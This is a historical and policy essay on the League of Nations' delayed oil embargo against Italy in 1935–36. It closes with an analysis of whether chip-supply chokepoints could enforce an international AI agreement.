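The British Cabinet discussed oil sanctions on 2 December. The *Evening Star* noted a report in *The Times* that the Cabinet was prepared to extend sanctions to oil if other nations did the same, and that ministers still hoped for a settlement. According to the *Manchester Guardian*'s *Virtual Ultimatum to Sir Samuel Hoare*, Laval told Hoare that France would have nothing to do with oil sanctions. Because Britain had made its consent depend on that of other nations, including France, a French refusal was enough to stop Britain too.

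The Hoare–Laval plan then halted the committee's work altogether. The French wanted Britain to promise to drop oil sanctions if Italy accepted the plan and Haile Selassie rejected it. The Cabinet refused on 10 December, according to Dulanty's *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (1935), but the embargo still stalled. Laval and Eden presented the plan to the Committee of Eighteen on 12 December, and the next day the chairman proposed that the committee do nothing to prejudice the negotiations. The British representative agreed, as Baldwin confirmed in a written answer (Hansard, 1935). On 19 December the committee postponed the oil ban indefinitely, while Laval fought what the Evening Post's *Oil Embargo* (1935) called "a rearguard action" to save the plan.

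By Christmas the plan had been abandoned, which removed the reason for the December delays, but oil did not return to the agenda. Eden told the Dominion representatives on 24 December that nobody in Geneva was keen to act on it for the moment. The American position was unclear, the president of Venezuela had just died, and the smaller American companies were selling Italy a great deal of oil. Eden also thought the financial sanctions were working. Sir John Cadman, head of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, had told him that Italy's supplies were falling short because it lacked cash. According to Dulanty, Eden said that oil sanctions had not been dropped but were "hardly expedient".

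Five days after Hoare told the Commons that an oil sanction was dangerous because it would be effective, Eden said that the experts might find it ineffective. The government's policy stayed the same even though its objection was now nearly the opposite.

Eden also had a personal reason to wait. He said that the Italians loathed him and that he meant to "keep quiet and go steadily" until the uproar over his appointment had passed. The South African representative told him that South Africa's government favoured oil sanctions, and New Zealand's representative had instructions to press for the fullest use of sanctions. This was during the Ethiopian counter-offensive, when the Italian army was in more trouble than at any other time in the war.

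### The technical study

The Cabinet discussed oil again on 15 January. According to a *Times* report carried in *Embargo on Oil*, the Cabinet still agreed in principle to an oil ban, on condition that all League members took part, that the ban did not fail, and that the League made the necessary inquiries. On 17 January Eden told the Dominion representatives that Mussolini would probably no longer treat oil sanctions as an act of war. If fear of war had been the main obstacle, Britain could now have asked for a starting date, but it asked for a study instead.

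On 22 January the Committee of Eighteen appointed experts to examine the oil trade "with a view to submitting an early report" (quoted in the chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II*). They reported three weeks later, on 12 February. On 6 November, eleven weeks before appointing them, the committee had made the ban conditional on an investigation. If it had ordered the study then, the experts could have reported by 27 November, two days before the meeting that Laval postponed. A November report would have lacked the American export figures for the end of the year, which turned out to be important, but governments would still have learned from it how much oil Italy had and which suppliers mattered.

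On 4 February Paul Bargeton and René Massigli, who ran the political department of the French Foreign Office, told an American diplomat that their policy was to delay oil sanctions. Massigli reckoned that the experts would need at least ten more days, that no meeting could take place before the end of the month, and that applying a ban could then take much longer. By then the rains would stop the fighting in Ethiopia, and Italians would begin to notice what the war was costing them. Their account is in US State Department records. The plan was coherent and did not require France to refuse anything. But it depended on the Italian army making little progress before the rains, and within a week of the conversation that army had begun the offensive that broke the Ethiopian front.

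British officials were hardly more eager. On 13 February F. C. Starling, head of the government's Petroleum Department, described to Gilbert four things the Committee of Eighteen might do:

1. Decide that an embargo could not work, and drop it.
2. Set a date for one, and cancel it as impracticable when the date arrived.
3. Impose one, and lift it later as ineffective.
4. Appoint another subcommittee to study how expensive an embargo would make Italy's oil.

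Starling thought the fourth possibility was the most likely. None of the four involved imposing an embargo and keeping it in place. He stressed that these were not firm plans, but they make it doubtful that the British government was already set on an embargo when Eden spoke to the Argentine ambassador. Eden may have been trying to keep the Latin American states from giving up on sanctions, in which some of them were losing interest.

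Meanwhile, Gilbert's informants assured him that Italy had paid in advance for several hundred thousand tons of Romanian oil under contracts made in January. They expected Romania to ask for an exemption for oil already paid for, so a good deal of oil might still reach Italy even if the League adopted a ban.

In the debate of 24 February, Lees-Smith urged Eden to propose the embargo himself. He said that small countries were afraid to propose it, and that if the Soviet Union did, every dictator in Europe would call it a communist attack on fascism. He thought France had become less of an obstacle. According to *Le Temps*, Flandin had told a parliamentary committee that France neither produced nor exported oil and must conform to the League's decision. Eden replied that oil was "a sanction like any other", to be judged by whether it would help to stop the war, and that the government had not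 yet decided.

### The Cabinet of 26 February

The Cabinet decided two days later, after a very long discussion, to support an oil sanction. Eden told the Dominion representatives on 29 February that he had gone into the meeting unsure and left with "no doubts at all" that this was the only thing for Britain to do. Ministers had already accepted the principle and wanted to support the League, and they hoped to recover some of the standing in America that they had lost through the Hoare–Laval plan. They were still anxious to avoid taking the lead if they could.

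Another reason, Eden said, was that until fairly recently the British had thought the Italians "could not win through" in Ethiopia. This belief explains much of the earlier delay. According to Dulanty, the Italian victories of February had led the British to modify that opinion, if not to abandon it.

In January the war and the existing sanctions seemed to be wearing Mussolini down, so an oil embargo did not seem urgent. In Paris, Massigli had also hoped that they would wear him down. Even Lees-Smith, who wanted the embargo at once, told the Commons on 24 February that Italy could not win in a single campaign and faced a war of several years. Dulanty recorded that on 17 January Eden and Drummond could not say how the war would end, so Smith is writing with hindsight when he says that Italian success was apparent by the first weeks of 1936.

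Waiting was reasonable on that assumption, but only Italian victories could disprove it, and a government that waited for them was bound to act too late for an embargo to affect the campaign.

### The objections in late February

The objections to an oil ban had changed since December, though not all in the same direction.

| Objection | By late February | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mussolini would attack | Weaker | Eden and Drummond thought an attack much less likely |
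| The navy was not ready | Weaker | The supply line in Egypt was better, and the Cabinet was withdrawing two ships |
| Britain would fight alone | Weaker | Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia had given assurances, and naval talks with France had advanced |
| American oil would fill the gap | Stronger | American sales had grown, and the Senate committee had declined to limit them |
| France did not want an oil ban | Little changed | French officials were openly playing for time |

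The legal status of the Suez Canal had no bearing on whether members could stop selling oil.

The British Cabinet chose the embargo in February, even though the problem of American oil looked worse than it had in December: the experts had confirmed it, and Congress was not going to solve it. American oil was therefore probably not the decisive objection. Fear of war fits the timing better, but it had largely faded by mid-January, nearly six weeks before the Cabinet acted. News of the Italian victories came just before the change of policy, and Eden said it had affected his thinking.

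This does not prove that the Italian victories decided the matter. Eden spoke of "cumulative arguments", and he was explaining a policy to governments whose support he wanted. Ministers might also have refused to act on the bad news from Ethiopia if they had still expected Mussolini to bomb the fleet. The embargo probably became possible because war seemed less likely, and the prospect of an Italian victory made it seem urgent.

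### Geneva, 2 March

Eden went to Geneva without knowing what France would do. A Foreign Office official had told him that Mexico and the Soviet Union strongly favoured the embargo and that Romania would probably join it and ask for compensation later.

At the meeting of the Committee of Eighteen, Eden proposed an oil embargo. Flandin proposed instead to refer the whole dispute to the Committee of Thirteen (all the Council's members except Italy and Ethiopia) for another attempt at peace, and the Committee of Eighteen agreed. The American ambassador in Rome, Breckinridge Long, was with Fulvio Suvich, a senior official of the Italian Foreign Ministry, when the news arrived, and Suvich was pleased. On 3 March the Committee of Thirteen appealed to both sides to open negotiations immediately, and arranged to meet on the 10th to consider their replies. People in Geneva commonly called this a French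 victory, according to US State Department telegrams.

The British Cabinet had voted to support the oil embargo, and Eden proposed it, but Flandin obtained the delay in March. Accounts that say the Cabinet blocked the embargo that month therefore blame the wrong government. Britain shares the blame for the larger failure because it agreed to the postponements of November and December, asked for the study in January, and accepted another adjournment in March. Flandin had promised the French deputies that he would conform to the League's decision, and by preventing the League from making one, he could say that he had kept his word.

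Flandin was responding to a different Italian threat from the one that had alarmed Hoare, which the British had by then stopped fearing. On 27 February Mussolini had told the French ambassador in Rome that if the League imposed more sanctions, Italy would leave it immediately and keep a free hand in Europe. He added that he would do this reluctantly, because he wanted to go on working with Britain and France. He did not threaten to attack anybody. This threat was much more believable than the earlier one, and it was aimed at France, which could not ignore it because it feared losing Italy's help against Germany.

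By March an oil embargo could do little to help the Ethiopian army. Members had taken thirty days to put the October sanctions into effect after adopting the last of them. At the same pace, an oil embargo adopted on 2 March would have started on 1 April, the day after the battle of Maychew. The delays of November and December had harmed Ethiopia far more, because they took up the months when its armies could still hold the Italians.

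The postponements also hurt Ethiopian morale. Cornelius Engert, the American minister in Addis Ababa, wrote in May that a "profound feeling of pessimism and disillusionment" had spread when people learned that there would be no oil embargo. He regarded both the Hoare–Laval plan and Flandin's peace offer as attempts to gain time. Engert believed that a complete embargo on raw materials would have forced Italy to withdraw. This is doubtful, because the army needed only a small share of Italy's oil.

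### The Rhineland and after

Ethiopia accepted the appeal on 5 March. Italy agreed in principle to talks on 8 March, but its newspapers insisted that the League regard Ethiopia as the aggressor and that negotiations start from the military situation. Hitler had sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March, and on 10 March, when the Committee of Thirteen was due to study the replies, Eden was in Paris discussing Germany with the French, Belgians and Italians.

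France urgently needed Italy's help because Italy was a guarantor of the Locarno treaty, which Germany had just broken. The Italian ambassador said that Italy could take on no obligations while under sanctions. Flandin, who eight days earlier had been delaying a new sanction against Italy, suggested that withdrawing the existing ones would easily solve this. According to the British Cabinet minutes, Eden told his colleagues on 11 March that he had given the idea no encouragement.

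At that meeting the ministers discussed economic sanctions against Germany, but not an oil sanction against Italy. One objection was that the United States might refuse to cooperate, and the sanctions would then fail without a blockade. Flandin had won the March postponement five days before German troops moved into the Rhineland, so the Rhineland crisis did not cause it. But the crisis gave France a much stronger reason to make the postponement permanent, and it left Britain with little attention or military strength to spare for a quarrel with Italy.

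The oil ban now depended on a series of other events. On 6 April Eden told the Commons that the Committee of Eighteen would meet only when the Committee of Thirteen had reached a decision, and that the Thirteen's chairman was still trying to bring the two sides together (Hansard, 1936). Mussolini could therefore delay the process by negotiating slowly. A few days later Flandin told Aloisi that there would be no sanctions against Italy as long as he was minister, presumably meaning new ones. Aloisi replied that Mussolini wanted a delay of only fifteen days, which Mussolini thought would be enough to occupy Addis Ababa, though it took him just over three weeks.

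## Unstated interests and how historians weigh the reasons

By the spring of 1936, British and French ministers had given so many reasons for delay that critics suspected them of hiding the real ones. Smith notes that Leo Amery, a Conservative politician, hinted in his memoirs that his friends in the government had staged the affair to get rid of the League before they rearmed.

A stated reason moved ministers if they would have acted differently without it. Otherwise it was a pretext, even if it was true. For example, American companies could have replaced much of the oil that League members withheld, but a minister who had already decided against an embargo could still have used that fact as an excuse.

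Private papers can help historians tell reasons from pretexts, because ministers had less need to please voters when writing to colleagues. It also helps to check whether ministers' reasons stayed consistent over time. Hoare and Eden gave nearly opposite objections to an oil sanction within five days of each other in December, so it is hard to believe that either objection had settled the matter. The best evidence is usually what ministers did once an obstacle had gone. If they still did nothing, that obstacle was probably not what had stopped them.

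Even this test can mislead. If fear of Italy and the availability of American oil had each been enough to prevent an embargo, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, so both would look like pretexts even though both were genuine reasons.

### The government's oil company

The British government owned £7.5 million of the £13.45 million of ordinary shares in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, or about 56 per cent. It had gained control of the company, then called Anglo-Persian, under an Act of 1914, when the navy was about to convert from coal to oil, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. On 5 December 1935 the Labour MP Hugh Dalton told the Commons that the company's shipments to Italy had risen by 80 per cent in the first seven months of the year. The company had just declared its first interim dividend since 1930. Dalton said that "profits are also being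 made" while men were being killed in Ethiopia, and that the Treasury was taking more than half of those profits.

Hoare replied that Dalton was wrong. According to Hansard (1935), he said that the company had shipped considerably less oil to Italy and its colonies in the first eleven months of 1935 than in the same months of 1934, and that the fall had been sharpest from August to October. Both men could have been right. Official Italian figures in Hansard show the following imports from Iran:

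| Period | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| January–June 1934 | 79,600 |
| July–December 1934 | 141,000 |
| January–June 1935 | 151,400 |

Imports in the first half of 1935 were 90 per cent higher than a year earlier, which supports Dalton. If imports in the second half of 1934 came in evenly, Italy received about 197,000 tonnes in the first eleven months of that year. For Hoare's statement to be true, Italy must have received less than 46,000 tonnes from July to November 1935, or about 9,000 a month, compared with 25,000 a month earlier in the year. Such a steep fall is plausible, since Persia's share of the Italian market also collapsed that autumn in Eden's later figures. It does not prove that the company had scruples, because its head, Sir John Cadman, told Eden that Italy was short of cash.

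The government did not try very hard to find out where the oil went. In answers recorded in Hansard, Captain Harry Crookshank, the Secretary for Mines, said that Anglo-Iranian itself sold very little in Italy, but that other companies bought its oil and sent some there. Five days later he told another MP that he had no information on how much oil foreign companies were reselling to Italy, and he would not ask Anglo-Iranian for details of its sales. He also conceded that a marketing company partly owned by Anglo-Iranian had increased its shipments to Italy's East African colonies, although its share of the trade there had fallen. He said the government had not given its directors on the Anglo-Iranian board any special instructions.

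This was embarrassing for a government that was leading sanctions, but it is weak evidence that dividends decided the policy. The company's Italian trade was shrinking when ministers first had to decide about oil, and in February the Cabinet chose to support an embargo. Hoare said he opposed stopping the company's sales because Britain should not act alone, and he gave the same answer to people who wanted to close the canal. Strang does not include oil profits among the reasons for leaving out oil. The companies stood to lose customers to American competitors, so they had an interest in the objection about American oil, but ministers had good trade figures to support that objection regardless of what the companies wanted.

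Critics also allege that oil companies privately assured Rome that they would keep supplying it. Dalton had good reason to mention such assurances in his speech, but he did not. Without a company or Italian document to support it, the allegation is only a rumour. Even a genuine assurance would mainly show what the companies wanted, unless ministers had known of it and approved.

### The Peace Ballot and the election

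The Peace Ballot was an unofficial referendum in which the League of Nations Union polled the British public on the League and disarmament. About eleven million people took part. Mulder's history of interwar sanctions, *The Economic Weapon* (2022), gives the results, which the Union announced on 27 June 1935.

| Measure against an aggressor | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | 10 million | 0.6 million |
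| Military sanctions, if necessary | 6.7 million | 2.3 million |

About two million people answered neither yes nor no on military sanctions, so roughly six in ten of all those who took part supported them. People chose whether to take part, and the organisers were campaigning for the League, so the ballot probably exaggerated public support. But eleven million people took part a few months before an election, so politicians could not ignore the result.

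Strang finds that by-elections in 1934 and 1935 had already convinced the Cabinet that it faced a crushing defeat if it did not impose sanctions. The Conservatives therefore adopted Labour's policy of supporting the League. According to *An Infinite Scorn*, Farrell's 2025 master's thesis on British and French policy in the crisis, their manifesto put the League first among twelve policies and called it "the keystone of British foreign policy". Dalton complained that the government had used Eden as "a sort of decoy duck" to attract the Union's supporters.

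Farrell adds that Baldwin assumed voters were deeply afraid of war. If so, his safest policy was to impose visible sanctions that Mussolini would tolerate. The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Hoare ruled out military sanctions three weeks before the election of 14 November. Eight days before the election, the Committee of Eighteen accepted an oil ban in principle but set no starting date. Hoare and Laval agreed on their peace plan 24 days after the election.

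However, the election explains why Britain imposed sanctions much better than why it left out oil. An oil embargo was an economic sanction, and ten million people had just voted for economic sanctions. If ministers had only been waiting for the election to pass, they could have pressed for the embargo from 15 November. Instead, on 23 November, they agreed to Laval's request for a delay. In December the public outcry over the peace plan forced them back towards the League.

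The electoral explanation is more convincing for the canal than for oil sanctions. Closing the canal would have been a military sanction, which had much less support, and a battle with the Italian navy in early November could have ruined Baldwin's campaign. But his ministers did not reconsider closure after winning, so their objection evidently did not depend on the election.

### Fear of what would follow Mussolini

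Critics also suspected that ministers wanted to keep Mussolini in power because his fall might bring chaos or communism to Italy. They could cite what Hoare said on 5 December, two days before he met Laval in Paris. He asked the Italians to dismiss "the suspicion that we wish to weaken Signor Mussolini's own position" or to destroy the Fascist regime. He said Britain was anxious to see a strong Italy under a strong government of whatever form the Italian people wanted.

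There was also a good deal of sympathy for Mussolini in Britain. Smith observes that open admiration for him was not limited to British fascists. Farrell reports that most British generals and admirals were politically conservative and personally sympathetic to Mussolini. He also cites the political scientist Randall Schweller's suggestion that Britain's Conservatives feared class conflict more than war.

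None of this shows that ministers withheld oil to save the regime. Hoare was appealing to Mussolini just before peace talks and would have wanted to reassure him anyway. He did not mention communism. Schweller's point is about British Conservatives and class conflict, and an officer could admire Mussolini without expecting a revolution if he fell. When Eden told the Dominion representatives in January about growing discontent in Italy, he treated it as a reason to worry less about an attack. The sanctions already in force were meant to exhaust Italy's money within about a year, a strange plan for people terrified of an Italian collapse, though they could have hoped that Mussolini would negotiate first.

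The timing of the February decision does not settle whether ministers had held back because they feared Mussolini's fall. He was winning by then, so an embargo was less likely to bring him down than in January. Ministers who feared his fall might have waited for that moment, but so might ministers who had thought an embargo unnecessary until Ethiopia began to lose, which is closer to what Eden told the Dominions. A private paper in which a minister weighed the danger of an Italian revolution would greatly strengthen the case that this fear influenced policy. On the evidence here, political sympathy probably made other arguments for caution more welcome, but it is unlikely to have been decisive.

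### The Maffey report

In late January 1935 the Italian government asked what interests Britain had in Ethiopia. The British government gave the question to a committee of civil servants under Sir John Maffey, the senior official at the Colonial Office. The committee reported on 18 June, but Britain never sent Italy a specific reply. Eden later explained that by June Italy's preparations had put Ethiopia's independence in doubt, so Britain's interests had become secondary to its duties to the League.

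The *Giornale d'Italia* published the report in February 1936. Besides the finding that no vital British interest required resistance to an Italian conquest, the summary in Papers Past's *Britain's Interest in Abyssinia* lists these conclusions:

1. Italy would do its utmost to gain control of Ethiopia in the coming years.
2. As far as Britain's local interests went, it was "a matter of indifference" whether Ethiopia stayed independent.
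3. An independent Ethiopia would be better for the defence of the empire, but the danger from an Italian one was distant and depended on a war with Italy, which seemed improbable.
4. Britain's principal interest was in Lake Tana, where the Blue Nile rises, and the Nile basin.

The Spectator's *A Rash Publication* (1936) summed up the committee's view as being that Italian control would probably be slightly to Britain's advantage.

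Eden defended the report on 24 February. According to Hansard (1936), he said that the committee's task was only to establish facts, not to consider Britain's policy or its duties under the Covenant. He argued that the findings proved Britain had acted with "no selfish or ulterior motive". Most English newspapers agreed, according to Papers Past's *Secret Report*, and the *Daily Herald* sarcastically thanked Mussolini for reflecting credit on Britain.

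This was a good answer to the Italian charge that Britain was using the League to protect its empire, but it did not answer people who thought Britain was doing too little. If Ethiopia's independence hardly mattered to British interests, ministers had only their commitment to the League to weigh against the possible loss of battleships. The committee's findings therefore help explain why even a small risk seemed too large to ministers.

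Still, the report did not determine British policy. Hoare received it in June, yet in September he promised collective resistance to aggression. The report also contains no specific reason to allow Italy oil or use of the canal. But ministers could not have been using it as a pretext, because they kept it secret until an Italian newspaper printed it.

### How historians rank the reasons

Historians mostly agree about which considerations mattered and disagree about their order, partly because they have worked from different papers.

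| Historian | Main evidence | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Baer | The diplomacy of League members | Members' separate interests, which the League could not override |
| Smith | British Cabinet and Foreign Office papers | The wish to save the League without using force |
| Strang | Archives in Italy, Britain, Geneva and the United States | Avoiding war with Italy, and the lack of control over American oil |
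| Mulder | Papers of British and French sanctions planners | The belief that Italy would run out of money |
| Farrell | Published histories, memoirs and speeches | The conflict between supporting the League and keeping Italy as a partner against Germany |

Mulder's explanation is the most distinctive. In 1935 British planners thought foreign currency was the weakest part of the Italian economy. The Bank of Italy held £92 million in reserves in July, and the planners calculated that closing League markets to Italian goods could cut the country's hard-currency earnings by up to 73 per cent. They saw no need for drastic measures to deny Italy particular goods as long as it "pays through the nose" for them. The Treasury economists Ralph Hawtrey and S. D. Waley estimated that the reserves would then pay for nine to fifteen months of imports, while French military intelligence estimated ten months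 at most. Most European military experts thought conquering Ethiopia would take more than one dry season, so on these estimates Mussolini would have run out of money before he could win.

The evidence suggests that this belief was a genuine reason. It appears in confidential papers, some written before the invasion, and agrees with what Eden told the Dominions at Christmas. It also fits the Cabinet's change of mind, which came just after Italian victories had made a long war look less likely. But the belief was connected to the fear of war. Mulder notes that draining Italy's currency also appealed to governments because it seemed less provocative than cutting off its supplies. Ministers may have believed the financial forecasts partly because doing so let them avoid a dangerous choice.

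Mulder is less reliable on some of the decisions about oil. He writes that Hoare and Laval ruled out an oil embargo in September, but Laval's accounts of their agreement mention military sanctions, a blockade and the canal, not oil. Mulder also describes Eden as the only minister still pressing for the embargo in March, but Dulanty recorded on 29 February that the British government had decided to support it. That decision helps Mulder's argument, because ministers became willing to ban oil soon after the financial plan began to look too slow.

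Strang gives American oil more weight. Indra (2024), in *Reassessing the topic of oil sanctions*, a student thesis that compares the main accounts, reports that an earlier article by Strang treats the League members' lack of control over the oil market as the main reason they did not ban oil sales to Italy. This explanation fits the British request for a technical study in January but fits the February decision poorly, because the Cabinet moved towards an embargo as the American problem grew worse. Strang's emphasis on avoiding war with Italy fits events in both months better, since the fear of an attack had faded by February.

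Baer puts more emphasis on deliberate delay. According to Indra, Baer shows that Britain and France slowed the League's work so they could seek a settlement outside it, and that their statements in Geneva differed sharply from what their governments were discussing at home. The postponements of November and December support this reading. Indra complains that both Baer and Strang neglect British and French interests in the Horn of Africa, but the Maffey report suggests that Britain's interests there were small.

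The German-language historian Aram Mattioli is harsher. In Indra's summary, he argues that the League never meant to protect Ethiopia and never considered going beyond the first sanctions. Indra objects that this treats the League, Britain and France as a single actor. The British government's decision to support an oil sanction is also hard to reconcile with Mattioli's argument.

Farrell's thesis adds a theory of state behaviour more than new evidence. He argues that the Foreign Office, the Treasury, the Colonial Office and the armed services all favoured appeasing Italy, and that public opinion alone demanded support for the League. Holt (2011), in *‘No more Hoares to Paris’*, also stresses public opinion, which he sets against the government's wish to limit any breach with its allies. He concludes that the case exposes weaknesses in explanations based on rivalry between departments. The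 two accounts are easy to reconcile. Britain would probably not have led any sanctions if the departments had had their way, but the departments could still have helped to keep the sanctions mild.

Historians disagree less about the canal. Farrell reports that Hoare briefly considered closing it to Italian traffic and that Vansittart, his senior official, called the idea "inconceivable". Mulder thinks legal and strategic reasons both counted. He also reports that the Italian army had stored large amounts of fresh water in Aden, Port Sudan and Mombasa, all under British control, and that British planners considered forbidding its export. They decided against it because they regarded it as a military action. A ban would have raised neither of the other main objections, the American problem and the Constantinople Convention, so its rejection suggests that the wish to avoid anything resembling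 war was a genuine reason.

Mulder sees prejudice in this decision as well, because in the 1920s the same planning body had readily proposed cutting off food and fuel to the Chinese population. But the Chinese Nationalists could not have sunk British battleships, so fear of retaliation could also explain the difference.

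## Whether supply chokepoints would be used against a state that breaks an AI agreement

A chokepoint is a route or supply that a target needs and that few others control. The Suez Canal fitted this description much better than oil did, because Britain and France could have shut the canal, while League members could not control the world's oil. The supply of advanced AI chips also fits it well. Proposals to limit AI by international agreement depend on controlling these chips, and some include withholding them from a government that breaks the rules.

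### Who controls the chips

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips need. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. High-bandwidth memory, another essential part, comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, according to a separate MIRI post.

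The governments of these countries could stop most of the supply by refusing export licences. China has an emerging chip industry but could not do the same. It does control materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of some of them in 2025.

### What the proposals would do

MIRI's draft would ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Members would have to put every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would track the chips. If a member seemed to be cheating, the others could take these steps:

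1. A member raises its concern. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The Executive Council can order an inspection of a suspected site, which the host must open within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. Members can restrict trade and assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
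5. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project by computer, seize the chips or bomb the facilities.

In an emergency, a member could go straight to the fifth step. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, even without a violation.

Under the draft, members promise not to treat "measured Protective Actions" as provocative or retaliate against them. Read literally, this covers sabotage and air strikes but not sanctions, which the same article lists among the things to try before Protective Actions. The gap may be a drafting mistake, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts trade restrictions among the actions that the article authorises. It matters because a chip embargo would probably come before any strike, and the offender could retaliate against the embargo without breaking an explicit promise.

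Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, have less faith in treaties and expect governments to break any that are not backed by the threat of force. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power refrains from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals would wreck any project that threatened to dominate them. The rivals would start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. This sequence does not include trade sanctions, and the strategy would use chip controls mainly against terrorists and small pariah states.

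Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that a rival who knows the sequence in advance will not mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger war. They also expect some cyberattacks to leave so few traces that they cause little diplomatic trouble. These assumptions conflict, because an attack that looks like a technical fault cannot also be a clear warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if every major government believes that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

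MIRI's draft cites the sanctions and attacks on Iran, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the sanctions on North Korea as precedents for enforcement. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws its precedents from the Cold War. The League's problems over oil and the canal would also arise for a chip embargo, though neither document makes the comparison with 1935.

### Embargoes and acts of war

A ban on chip sales is a refusal to trade, like the oil sanction, and the target could still call it an act of war. Italy called the oil sanction one, and Mussolini threatened to fight over it, even though Italy had agreed to such penalties in advance by accepting Article 16 of the League Covenant.

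MIRI's no-reprisals promise has a similar weakness, because it matters most when a government has already broken the agreement. It could still help, because another member that had promised not to treat enforcement as aggression would find it harder to side with the offender. Countries that never joined would not have made this promise, though they would be refused chips from the start.

The British feared a "mad dog act" because they doubted that Mussolini would calculate as they did. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that their system also requires rational opponents, and they want to stop chip smuggling partly to keep extremists from getting large numbers of chips. But a rational government could also fight over a chip embargo if it believed that superintelligence was close and would make it safe from every rival. Its leader might expect to gain far more than the colony Mussolini stood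 to gain.

### Chips already in use

Suppliers outside an embargo would have more trouble replacing chips than American companies would have had replacing oil. Those companies increased their monthly sales to Italy thirteenfold in a year, using existing wells and refineries. A new chip supplier would first have to build factories, and the countries that make the necessary machines would be among those refusing to sell.

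Existing stocks are a bigger problem. Italy would have burned its oil within a few months, but chips typically remain useful for a few years. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. The table extends their estimate to larger clusters, on the assumption that the chips work equally efficiently at any scale, and adds a training run a hundred times bigger.

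| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, and passing the legal limit would not by itself produce one. Still, a government with 100,000 chips could do a great deal of forbidden training before a lack of new chips held it back. An embargo would limit how much computing the government could add and would weaken it over several years. An embargo could therefore work well against a country with few chips but rather badly against one that had prepared.

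The draft would address this by putting large clusters under inspection, and it allows for devices that could switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, or that chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep running. Such devices would make the chokepoint much more powerful because enforcers could shut down chips a country already had. But Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five more years to make the devices secure against a determined government, and they know of no significant recent progress.

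The strength of the chokepoint also depends on which country breaks the agreement.

| Offender | Who would have to withhold supplies | What the offender could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| A small country | The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Its existing chips, and smuggling |
| China | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Its existing chips, its own chip industry, and smuggling |
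| The United States | Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Its existing chips, and the companies that design most of the world's supply |

MIRI argues that no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips if the United States, China and their close allies all cooperated. This is persuasive if the offender is a small country, but it does not help much if the offender is China or the United States, which have the most advanced AI programmes and would be the agreement's two main enforcers.

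### The rare-earth dispute

Italy could threaten British ships but had little economic power over Britain. China can retaliate against an embargo with one of its own, as it did in 2025. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

In April 2025, during a tariff war, the United States began requiring licences for sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China introduced export controls on certain rare earths the same month. In July the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked this to the negotiations over rare-earth magnets.

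The dispute resumed on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China widened its rare-earth controls and also restricted exports of some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. President Donald Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of the month, China paused its new controls for a year and the United States suspended its ownership rule.

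By late 2026 the two governments had prolonged this truce but not replaced it. On 9 November China extended its pause on new rare earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States further restricted China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides did not resolve the dispute (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

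On 24 November China also extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. The suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but China still forbids sales of dual-use goods to American military users. By extending its concessions only two months at a time, China can keep the threat of withdrawing them immediate.

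The dispute is good evidence that a government will give up some chip controls when the target can hurt it in return. The United States dropped its licensing obstacle to the H20 within three months and suspended the ownership rule within about six weeks. However, in both cases it was competing for advantage rather than punishing a broken AI agreement, so it had less reason to put up with a long shortage than it would if it feared for its survival. Even under the Chinese threat, it kept its older controls on the most advanced chips, and it added new ones in November 2026 despite the truce.

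The enforcers could prepare for this kind of retaliation by stockpiling rare earths and paying for refineries outside China before an agreement took effect. New refineries take years to build, so a government that started only after a violation would be as unprepared as Britain was at Malta.

### Allies and vetoes

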